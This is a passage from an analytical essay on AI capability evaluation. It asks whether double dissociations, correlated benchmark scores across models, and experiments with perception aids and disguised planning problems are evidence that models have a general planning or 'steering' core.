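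The extreme copies look like evidence for two mechanisms only if the other copies go unreported. Juola and Plunkett compare this to a neurologist in an emergency ward. Most patients with head injuries have an unremarkable mixture of problems, but journals report the rare, striking cases. Researchers who examine enough patients will find opposite profiles even if the profiles arise by chance.

A larger version of the experiment, by Plunkett and Bandelow in 2006, shows how much selection matters. As Davies reports, they damaged a network of this kind 13,720 times, removing 1% of its connections each time. They counted a copy as dissociated if it kept at least 95% of its original performance on one kind of verb and no more than 50% on the other. By this standard, 126 copies kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, and one copy did the opposite. If someone picks two copies at random,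 the chance of getting a double dissociation is

2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

But someone who searches all the copies will find a double dissociation, because 126 of the roughly 94 million possible pairs form one.

Plunkett and Bandelow would expect damage to two separate routes to produce more equal numbers than 126 and one. This suggests that researchers should count how often each deficit occurs, rather than stop at one example of each. The imbalance also fits Bullinaria's finding that regular items survive damage better, but it doesn't show whether the single reverse case would occur in a much bigger network.

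AI evaluators have many chances to pick out striking cases. With 30 models and 40 benchmarks, there are 435 pairs of models and 780 pairs of benchmarks, so there are 339,300 possible comparisons. If accidents of training make just one comparison in 10,000 look like a striking crossover, about 34 will. An article about only the best of these could be very misleading even if every detail were accurate.

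Repeating the tests would not solve this problem. It would expose crossovers that came from lucky answers, but Juola and Plunkett's damaged networks really had opposite deficits and would show them again on a retest. Similarly, a developer could train 1,000 copies of one model from different random starting points and publish the two with the most different strengths, and both profiles might be stable. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the models and tasks before they see the scores, or by reporting the whole distribution of scores.

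### Inference to the best explanation

Defenders of neuropsychology reply that the inference to separate systems never needed to be certain, so these demonstrations don't undermine it. Davies, following Coltheart, points out that no science can deduce a theory from its evidence with certainty. Researchers infer separate systems from a double dissociation because separate systems are the best explanation available. A doctor infers measles from a rash in the same way, and the rash is still evidence of measles even though other diseases can cause rashes.

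Reading aloud is a good example. After brain injury, one patient, KT, read regular words and made-up words perfectly but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". Another, WB, read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. The traditional explanation is that people have two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and another that applies rules about letters. But a single mechanism can read both irregular and made-up words, which supporters of this explanation had assumed was impossible. By 1996, Plaut and colleagues had built a network with one route that read all of the nearly 3,000 words in its training and did about as well as adults on made-up words.

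But when the network's builders tried to explain patients like KT and WB, they also used two routes, one direct and one that goes through a word's meaning. Unlike in the traditional theory, both routes can read irregular words. The two camps still disagree about what the routes do, but their theories have become more similar, partly because of these patients. Double dissociations can therefore be very useful even though they don't settle how much two tasks share.

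Davies uses Bayes' rule to show how a double dissociation can support one theory over another. In the example, the brain has only two sides, and two patients each have an injury on one side. If a single system does both tasks, the chance that the patients show a double dissociation is assumed to be 0.1%. If there are two systems, they might both be spread across the whole brain, in which case the chance is still 0.1%. Or each might have its own side, in which case the chance is 10% if the injuries are on different sides and zero if they are on the same side, which averages 5%. If the two arrangements are equally likely, the overall chance with two systems is 2.55%, so a double dissociation favours two systems over one by 25.5 to 1.

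This reply preserves the ordinary practice of neuropsychology, but with major limitations. The figure of 25.5 comes from invented probabilities. For real networks, Davies can use Plunkett and Bandelow's results to estimate the chance of a double dissociation with a single route, but only suggests how someone might estimate it for two routes. A theory with two systems also predicts nothing about patients without added assumptions about where the systems are and how injuries affect them. Evidence that favours two systems over one rival may not favour them over another, such as Plaut's two shared stages.

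Selecting pairs of patients for their profiles weakens the evidence further. Davies's calculation is for two patients chosen without regard to their profiles. Suppose researchers look at 1,000 separate pairs and publish one that shows a double dissociation. With a single system, the chance that at least one pair shows one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With two systems on different sides of the brain, it is practically certain, and with two spread-out systems the chance is again about 63%, so the average for two systems is about 82%. The evidence favours two systems by only 1.3 to 1.

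The same pair of patients can be strong evidence for separate systems or almost none, depending on how the researchers found them. Someone who starts out 80% confident in a single system should drop to about 14% if the ratio is 25.5, but only to about 76% if it is 1.3.

### Compatible with a core, but no evidence for one

These examples show that two models with opposite strengths could have the same planner, so opposite strengths don't rule out a general steering core. But separate planners would also explain the scores, usually more simply, so the scores are no evidence for a core and may be some evidence against one. Plaut's network shows that one system can behave like two, not that any particular brain or AI model is such a system.

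Anyone who defends a general core should therefore name the mechanism behind the dissociation and test it. In the robot and syntax example, evaluators could teach one model the robot's command format and give the other a tool that corrects its syntax. If both models then did well at both tasks, small task-specific parts would explain the double dissociation. As with Astra and the laundry, though, this would not show that either model uses the same planner for both tasks.

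## What correlated scores across models show

A pair of models with opposite strengths may be just the most striking pair among thousands. Researchers can avoid this problem by analysing many models and many tests together, as psychologists have long done with people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For example, someone with a good vocabulary is usually above average at arithmetic and memory for digits, though these skills seem to have little in common. When scores on all the tests correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the average correlation in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, and that dogs, deer and orangutans show the pattern too.

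A language model that beats its rivals at mathematics will usually beat them at law and history too, and these correlations are even stronger among models than among people. They are good evidence of a statistical core. Whether they are also evidence of a mechanistic core depends on what causes them.

### How factor analysis finds a general factor

Factor analysis tests whether a few unseen quantities could account for many correlations. In the simplest version, each person has some amount of a general factor, g, and

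score on test i = λᵢ × g + (a part specific to test i)

The loading λᵢ measures how closely the test follows the general factor. If scores are in standard deviations, and the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

r = λᵢ × λⱼ

Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Vocabulary then correlates at 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates at 0.56 with puzzles. A researcher who knows only these correlations can calculate the loadings from them. For example, the square of the vocabulary loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9.

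With three tests, a single factor has three loadings to fit three correlations, so it will fit most sets of positive correlations. But a fourth test adds three correlations and only one loading. If the fourth test correlates at 0.54 with vocabulary, its loading must be 0.6, and it should correlate at 0.48 with arithmetic and 0.42 with puzzles. Other values would count against a single factor. Adding tests is therefore more useful here than with a single model's profile, where each new domain added more adjustable numbers than scores.

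The general factor's share of the variance is the average of the squared loadings, which is 57.5% for these four tests. In people it is usually 40 to 50%. Many studies of AI instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. If K tests all correlate at r, this first component's share is

[1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

For ten tests that correlate at 0.5, the share is 55%, while factor analysis would give 50%. The gap is larger when there are few tests. Even four uncorrelated tests give 25%, so a high share from a handful of tests is less impressive than it looks.

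A general factor can also be little more than an average score. *BenchScope* (2026) found that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the first component correlated at 0.999 with the share of problems solved. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the general factor as a statistic from the theory that a single mental capacity causes the correlations. Psychologists widely accept the statistic but have disagreed about its cause for more than a century.

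### Four explanations of the same correlations

Spearman proposed a common cause, a kind of mental energy that every test draws on, so that people who have more of it do better on all of them.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations don't require a common cause. Suppose the mind has 100 small elements, whose strengths vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. A person's score on a test is the sum of the strengths of its 50 elements. Two tests share 25 elements on average, and only the shared elements make their scores vary together, so the expected correlation is 25/50 = 0.5, close to the human average. Yet no general component produces this correlation. With ten tests, the chance that all of them use a particular element is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so probably none of the 100 elements is common to every test.

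Thomson's explanation is very hard to distinguish from Spearman's because both predict the same correlations, apart from small chance differences in how much the tests overlap. In Thomson's theory, if one test draws on a share p of the elements and another on a share q, their expected correlation is √p × √q. This has the same form as Spearman's λᵢ × λⱼ, with √p and √q as the loadings.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested that abilities become correlated because they help one another grow. Reading teaches children new words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In a simple version of this theory, each ability x has its own independent potential k, and gains a fraction m of the other ability:

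x₁ = k₁ + m × x₂

x₂ = k₂ + m × x₁

If the two potentials are unrelated and have equal variance, the abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). A modest m of 0.3 still gives a correlation of 0.55.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is the closest of the four to the idea of a bottleneck. A spatial puzzle needs spatial ability and a word puzzle needs verbal ability, but both also need executive processes, such as keeping attention on the goal and holding information in mind. Someone whose attention keeps wandering will do badly at both puzzles, however good their spatial and verbal abilities are. Different tests need different mixtures of several executive processes. The general factor results from the overlap between these mixtures and doesn't cause anything itself.

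All four explanations could apply to AI models, and they have different implications for a general steering core. A common cause might be a steering core, but it might also be a better memory for long texts. In Thomson's theory, any two tasks share half their machinery, but no component steers in all of them. In process overlap theory, executive processes have a large role and resemble steering because they keep a person on course towards a goal, but several processes share this work. Mutual help needs no shared machinery. A model that reads well can learn more mathematics from textbooks during training, even if it uses separate machinery for reading and mathematics.

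### Early studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they found that three factors explained the scores better than one. The factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), together accounted for 82% of the variance.

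Larger models tended to be better on all three factors. Models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). The second result makes sense because this training moves a model away from imitating ordinary text.

The evidence for three factors was weak, though. A common index of fit was 0.70, and psychologists usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, found similar factors, but it used the same 29 models. On reasoning, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11, and the next best model scored 1.04. Those two versions account for more than three-quarters of the variation in reasoning scores, so this factor mostly separates them from the other models.

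Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined specialist knowledge with reading.

The general factor was stronger in models than in people, partly because of the tests. Most were very reliable, since a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The tests were also quite similar to one another. None measured spatial ability, and the tests of European and American history correlated at 0.97. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor measured intelligence or just achievement.

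Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they examined were far less capable than those of 2026. But later studies have also found a strong general factor.

### Newer studies and a possible decline

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. They also gave ten models tests adapted from clinical psychology, in text and in pictures. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. But one test, a set of abstract puzzles in pictures, correlated with the standard benchmarks at only 0.09. The general factor may be weaker outside the popular benchmarks, though ten models are too few to establish much.

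Krakauer argues that it has also become weaker over time. The study covers 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, though many of their scores are missing. For models with complete results on four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, the results by period are:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
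| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation. Developers at first improved all their models in much the same way, by making them bigger, and later began to use different designs, tools and long chains of reasoning.

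This is plausible, but four models are too few to show it. Krakauer also randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, which removes any real correlation between the tests. The first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and it would do so more often with only four models. When Krakauer analysed all the models together, the first component stayed above 90%.

The correlations may also have fallen because the tests became too easy. Once the leading models get nearly full marks, the small differences between them are partly luck. Scores can then become less correlated even if the underlying ability is as general as before.

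Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from subtracting the first component from the scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations among the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. If one is high, the others must be low on average. When the remainders have equal variance, their average correlation has to be −1/4, whether or not trade-offs exist.

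The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairs may share something beyond the general factor, though it is hard to be sure with 19 models.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a second dimension, in a larger collection of benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variance and had a positive weight on every benchmark listed. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this combination as Claude. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Anthropic's, and the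 five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

Epoch AI uses this result to compare two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and a developer that improves this ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds.

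Epoch AI thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence is slight. A deep ability with a few bottlenecks would also produce a second dimension, for example if Claude models had the same planner as their rivals but poorer vision. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from similar cases, which could distort such a small component.

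The deep world doesn't have to contain a general steering core either, because its single ability could be learning from text, with separate machinery for steering in each domain.

### Differences between models and structure within them

The main problem with inferring a core from these studies is that they compare models with one another, while a core is a component inside a single model. People with long arms tend to have long legs because nutrition and genes affect the growth of both, but arms and legs are still separate limbs.

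Money can have the same effect on AI models. Suppose every model has ten separate skills. The strength of each skill is the sum of a part set by the developer's total budget, which is the same for all ten skills, and a part unique to that skill. If the budget part has three times the variance of the unique part, any two skills correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A general factor then accounts for 75% of the variance, the same share Haznitrama and colleagues found, even though no mechanism in any model serves more than one skill. A larger network, more training data and more careful engineering could all raise separate skills together.

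Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to measure the effect of model size using 4,395 models and 19 kinds of reasoning question. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Kearns argued that the factor was mostly a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. After Kearns controlled for that number, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

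Size therefore matters, but Kearns's conclusion is too strong. Three-quarters of the original correlation remained, and size explained less than half of the variation in the general factor. Kearns also found that the dominant factor split into three when the statistical model included size and an S-shaped relation between ability and score. But it split in almost the same way with the S-shaped relation alone, so accounting for size does not explain the split.

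The correlation that remains isn't necessarily due to a core, because models of the same size can differ greatly in the quality of their training data. Krakauer instead corrected for the general improvement over time, and the first component's share of the variance on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. But two models released in the same month may have had very different budgets. Researchers often can't correct for size because developers don't publish it. Krakauer found parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models.

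A strong core could also contribute nothing to the correlations. Factor analysis detects only differences between models. If all 156 models had equally good planners, the planners would have no effect on the general factor, which would reflect whatever did vary, such as knowledge or size.

Two abilities can even be positively correlated across models when improving one makes the other worse within a single model. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, but when a typist speeds up, they make more mistakes. Similarly, developers with more money may produce models that are better at both programming and poetry, even if extra training on programming makes any particular model worse at poetry.

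To learn about the structure within a model, researchers have to change the model selectively, such as by training one skill or disabling one part. Testing it at several stages of training is not enough, because nearly everything improves as training goes on. Burnell and colleagues suggested testing damaged versions of models for their own kind of analysis.

The positive manifold is therefore only weak evidence for a general steering core. A core that varied between models would produce it, but so would separate skills that developers improve together. A lack of correlation would have been more informative. If models that were much better at planning proofs were no better at planning software, it would be hard to argue that one planner handled both, unless a bottleneck hid the difference.

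### Answering questions and steering

Most of these benchmarks also measure something other than steering. The 19 tests in Kearns's study are all multiple-choice, and the software records which answer the model gives the highest probability. Ilić and Gignac's tests include choosing the likeliest ending to a story and answering questions about law, medicine and history. A hard question may require a plan, but a model that answers it in one step never has to act, see what happens and try something else. A general factor in such tests could reflect almost nothing but knowledge and comprehension.

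*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) provides better evidence that skill at steering is correlated across tasks, because it analyses 54 agentic benchmarks, in which models carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. A single factor again explained most of the variation among 16 combinations of model and harness, and differences in the harness added one more dimension. Twelve benchmarks were enough to represent the rest, since each of the other 42 correlated at 0.7 or more with at least one of them. But 16 combinations are very few for 54 benchmarks, and the developers with the most resources may simply have trained their models on more kinds of agentic task.

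The practical value of a general factor is also uncertain. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) studied benchmarks of economically valuable work using 421 model configurations. It found that tests of how these benchmarks fit with others and tests of prediction lead to different conclusions about them.

Factor analysis also has to leave out the most extreme weaknesses, where every model scores zero on a task. Scores that don't vary can't be correlated with scores on other tasks. All nine models scored zero on the robot's laundry, so that task can't be included until some models do better than others.

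## Testing whether perception or knowledge hides a skill

Evaluators can't learn anything from correlations across models about a task on which every model scores zero. An experiment on a single model can be more useful. If evaluators suspect that poor perception is hiding a skill, they can give the model the information it may have failed to perceive, leave the rest of the problem unchanged, and see whether its performance improves.

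The robot from the earlier example had a planning core of 0.9, knowledge of 0.9 and perception of 0.25, so it succeeded at about 20% of navigation tasks. If evaluators give it an exact list of wall and door positions, raising its perception to 1, its success rate should rise to 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 81%. Another robot also succeeds 20% of the time, but because it plans badly despite perfect perception. The list gives it no new information, so its score should stay near 20%.

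A recovery like the first robot's shows that a skill was hidden, but not that the same mechanism works in other domains. A failure to recover is harder to interpret because there may be several bottlenecks. If only the worst ability limits success, and a robot's sight and grip are both at 0.1, perfect sight alone leaves its success at 10%. Evaluators should therefore test the aids together as well as separately.

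### Making the test fair

The aid must not perform the skill being tested. In a maze, a list of the walls is a fair aid, but a line along the shortest route solves the maze for the model. Running the aid without the model is a useful check. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) did this with MolmoAct, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. Language models supervised MolmoAct and could accept, edit or replace each movement it proposed. All of them did far better at kitchen tasks with MolmoAct than without it. But MolmoAct did better still on its own, so this improvement is no evidence of a hidden skill in the language models. Three new tasks were more informative, because MolmoAct could not complete any of them alone. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of these, so it must have contributed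 something.

The aid should also make little difference to systems without the bottleneck. If a written description of a scene helps every system equally, it may just be making the task easier. Berman and colleagues replaced the robot's camera images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models improved, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 got slightly worse. We would expect this if the older models had trouble reading the images and the newer ones already got more from them than the descriptions contained.

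Finally, the type of error should change. A robot that walks into walls because it misjudges distances should stop doing so once the aid supplies the distances, and its remaining failures should have other causes. If it still walks into walls just as often, the aid has not fixed the supposed problem, even if the overall score has gone up.

The form of the aid matters too. Berman and colleagues gave the models depth maps, which show how far away everything in the picture is, but these made little difference to the robot arm's success. They also tried a cursor that a model could move over the picture to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Someone who had tried only the depth maps might have concluded that perception wasn't a bottleneck.

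They also tested planning without the camera. The models received an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all the commands for a four-legged robot in advance. Without practice, the models generally struggled. Misreading camera images can't explain this, although the models may have misread the map or not known how far each command would move the robot.

### The same test in text and in images

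Haznitrama and colleagues, who found a strong general factor in 156 models, also gave ten models a test of spatial working memory. A token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the model opens boxes one at a time to find it. The token then moves to a box that has not held it before, and the search continues until every box has held it. The hard version has 12 boxes and two tokens.

The score rewards finding tokens and penalizes avoidable mistakes, such as reopening a box that the player has just found empty:

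score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

A player who finds all the tokens in 40 guesses, 10 of them avoidable errors, scores 1 × 0.75 = 0.75.

Some versions showed the boxes in a picture, some described them in text, and some did both. The models always had a record of their earlier moves. Adding text to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989, nearly eliminating its errors.

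Eleven people took the same test, and their results suggest that text does not make the task easier in general. When they could see their past moves, adding text to the pictures raised their average on the hard version only from 0.957 to 0.976, but their scores were already close to perfect. When they had to remember their moves, they had more room to improve, but they still scored no higher with text (0.845) than with pictures alone (0.891).

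People had a different bottleneck. Showing them their past moves raised their average across all versions from 0.900 to 0.981, and they blamed their mistakes on forgetting which boxes they had opened. The same aid helped less on a card-sorting test that required inferring a hidden rule, which makes sense because the record of past moves never shows the rule.

GPT-5's improvement is open to dispute over what it means. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the text added no new information about the boxes and only made the existing information easier to reason about. They conclude that language models struggle to manipulate information they already have, whereas people struggle to remember information. They also point out that adding text to pictures rarely raised performance to the level achieved with text alone.

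For GPT-5, a perceptual bottleneck seems the better explanation. Even if a picture contains all the relevant information, a model that misreads it doesn't get that information. If GPT-5 were bad at keeping track of boxes and choosing the next one, it should also have made many mistakes when it had the text, but it scored 0.989.

The other models are harder to diagnose. If a model does well with text alone but badly with pictures and text, it can manipulate the information in at least one format. The picture may interfere. The answer format may also matter, since the text version numbers the boxes and the picture versions arrange them in a grid. Comparing pictures alone with pictures and text is therefore fairer than comparing pictures alone with text alone. For weaker models that also do badly with text alone, trouble manipulating the information is a more plausible explanation.

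The errors don't settle the question either. The stronger models mostly reopened boxes or chose ones that could no longer hold a token. Haznitrama and colleagues classify these errors as failures to keep track of the situation, but a model that mistakes an open box for a closed one will make the same errors. Evaluators could separate the two causes by asking the model to list the open boxes before each move.

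Haznitrama and colleagues also used Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the rules of a grid and fills in the missing cell. Models did better on the text version too, but the two versions contained different problems that required different reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate perception. The pictures used shapes, while the text used strings of characters with rules such as an even number of vowels. People averaged 81% on the pictures and about 43% on the text.

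### Perception errors in abstract puzzles

Many people have treated the ARC grid puzzles as a pure test of reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that models failed mainly because they misperceived the grids. They tested this with three sets of similar visual puzzles.

In the standard set-up, a model received all the pictures and gave an answer. In the two-stage set-up, a model first described each picture, and then a model solved the puzzle with the descriptions added. The describer saw only one picture at a time. This control is important because a describer that saw all the examples together could have worked out the rule and put it in the description.

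When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote descriptions for itself, its success rate on Mini-ARC, a simplified version of ARC, rose from 8% to 20%. The rate rose from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where the task is to find what one group of drawings has in common that another lacks.

The researchers also read the models' written reasoning and classified each failure by the earliest mistake. For a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the results were:

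| Outcome | Pictures only | Descriptions added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 13 |
| Perception error | 39 | 24 |
| Reasoning error | 5 | 13 |

Perception errors fell as expected, but reasoning errors increased because many more puzzles reached the reasoning stage. With pictures only, GPT-4o perceived 11 puzzles correctly and solved 6 of them, or 55%. With descriptions, it perceived 26 correctly and solved 13, or 50%. Its reasoning was therefore about equally reliable in both set-ups.

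These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much skill poor perception hid. If GPT-4o had perceived every puzzle correctly and still solved half of those it perceived, it would have scored about 50%. So Wang and colleagues are right that perception was the main bottleneck, but the puzzles also tested reasoning, and GPT-4o would still have had a large weakness there if its perception had been fixed.

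The best evidence for a hidden skill comes from ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model than GPT-4o, could evidently do most of the reasoning when GPT-4o described the pictures. It solved 22% of the puzzles from the pictures, 34.5% with its own descriptions, and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 93% by itself, so its descriptions closed 85% of the gap between the two models. In a sample of 50 puzzles, switching to GPT-4o's descriptions reduced LLaVA-1.5's perception errors from 25 to zero, while its reasoning errors rose only from 7 to 9.

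The gains from a model's own descriptions may not come only from better perception, although Wang and colleagues attribute them entirely to it. Writing a description also gives the model more computation. In addition, their instructions told the model to attend to features that people notice, such as objects and their colours, which narrows the search for a rule because the rules usually concern such features. Evaluators could check the effect of extra computation by having the model write equally long but uninformative text about each picture.

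Both models in this study are now very old, and frontier models have become excellent at this kind of puzzle. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average. The 2025 results are still a useful warning about interpreting low scores.

### Planning problems in disguise

Evaluators can test the role of knowledge by changing the words in a problem while keeping its logic. PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. If the green block is on the red one and the goal is to have red on blue, the solver must take green off red, put it down, pick up red, and stack it on blue.

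*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that Mystery Blocksworld renames the objects and relations in Blocksworld but keeps the rules for how each action changes the situation. "Unstack", for example, might become "feast". The solutions are the same apart from the names, and the prompt still states all the rules, so the model can in principle work out a plan. But it loses the help of what it has learned about blocks, such as the simple strategy of putting them all on the table and rebuilding the stacks from the bottom.

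The disguise reverses the usual test by removing familiar words rather than supplying something the model may lack. Performance should collapse if the model's skill depends on those words, but barely change if it depends only on the logic.

Early models mostly collapsed, which many researchers took as evidence that they were matching patterns in the wording and not planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show how much this has changed. They wrote 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld, deliveries by truck and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Then they replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The number of problems each system solved was:

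| System | Normal names | Random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program, is a useful control. It does not use the meanings of names, so its unchanged score confirms that the disguised problems are logically no harder than the originals.

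These problems are also much harder than PlanBench's. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while some of the new ones have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps. PlanBench is now easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, without special help.

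GPT-5.4 did much worse than that on its own, but scored 100% on three of the four sets with a method that uses PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Conventional planning programs can read PDDL, and when one of them finds the plan, the success shows that the model can translate the problem, but not that it can plan.

A model might also recognize a problem despite its disguise. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognized four of the eight types of problem from their structure, such as a grid with boxes to push. It may have remembered strategies for these from its training. But it never recognized the other four types, and the disguise lowered its score by seven on both groups, from 104 to 97 on the types it recognized and from 141 to 134 on the others. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success.

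The disguise made Gemini 3.1 Pro write far more reasoning, and the model sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Reaching this limit may explain some of its remaining losses.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually raised the share of renamed terms in Blocksworld from zero to 100%. The share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model never refused to try, and its additional failures came from malformed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point. These errors give some indication of what went wrong, because a planner that understood the rules but searched badly would tend to make legal moves that didn't reach the goal.

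### Whether a planner has to ignore content

Models do worse on planning problems when the names are disguised. This may be because they lack a content-independent planner, which would use only a problem's structure and so treat "unstack" and a random string alike. Or they may have such a planner but misread the description because the names are unfamiliar. The illegal moves that Debnath and colleagues observed fit both explanations. A model with no separate planner might choose moves by association with familiar words, which it couldn't do when the words are strange.

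Evaluators could distinguish these explanations by first teaching the model the new vocabulary, then asking it which actions are possible in different situations and what each would change. If it answers perfectly but still plans worse than it does with normal names, misunderstanding the rules doesn't fully explain the gap. If its planning recovers once it has learned the vocabulary, the planner was probably intact.

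People's reasoning also depends on content. In a task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, the logic is the same, but most people correctly check the beer drinker and the person who is under age. Dasgupta and colleagues later found similar effects of content in language models.

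This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a drop in performance proves a model can't reason, since the same standard would imply that people can't reason either. It is weaker as a defence of a general steering core, because people might also rely on several specialized skills. We also can't infer from it how large a drop to expect from a system with a core. For a fair comparison, people would need to get the same disguised planning problems, with as much time and paper as they wanted.

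A general steering core could plan in many domains and use knowledge of each to decide which moves to consider first. Such a core would work less well without familiar names. The large drops in earlier models are therefore evidence against a content-independent planner, but only weak evidence against a general core. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop shows that its planning skill doesn't depend much on the wording, but all eight types of problem are formal puzzles, so the result gives little indication of whether the same machinery would work for everyday planning, such as organizing a wedding.

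### Diagnosing the humanoid test

Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, was not designed to isolate bottlenecks. But it supplied some ingredients and left others to the model:

| Ingredient | Supplied by the test | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A simple statement of the objective | Working out the steps |
| Balance | A separate controller | Deciding where to go |
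| Memory | Files kept from five practice episodes | Deciding what to write in them |
| Perception | A camera in the robot's head | Finding objects and judging distances |
| Movement | Two hands with three fingers each | Writing code to control them |

The balance controller is a fair aid because it keeps the robot upright without steering it. The memory files are also fair because they contain only what the model wrote. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in the model's own compact notation, so memory files can preserve much of a model's planning.

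Many of Astra's 61 successes required little planning. Four tasks account for 40 of them: playing the toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor belt, and walking to a goal without moving any packages. The test supplied the melody for the piano, and all nine models completed every walking episode. The chess task required only checkmate in one move. These successes mainly show that Astra could see and move well enough to carry out simple plans. They are much weaker evidence of planning than its algorithm for spanning trees.

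Moving a box to a shelf gives better evidence of steering. When the robot's fingers can't grip the box reliably, lifting it between the palms is a good example of getting around an obstacle. But it is only modest evidence, because a model could have learned from its training data that people carry boxes this way.

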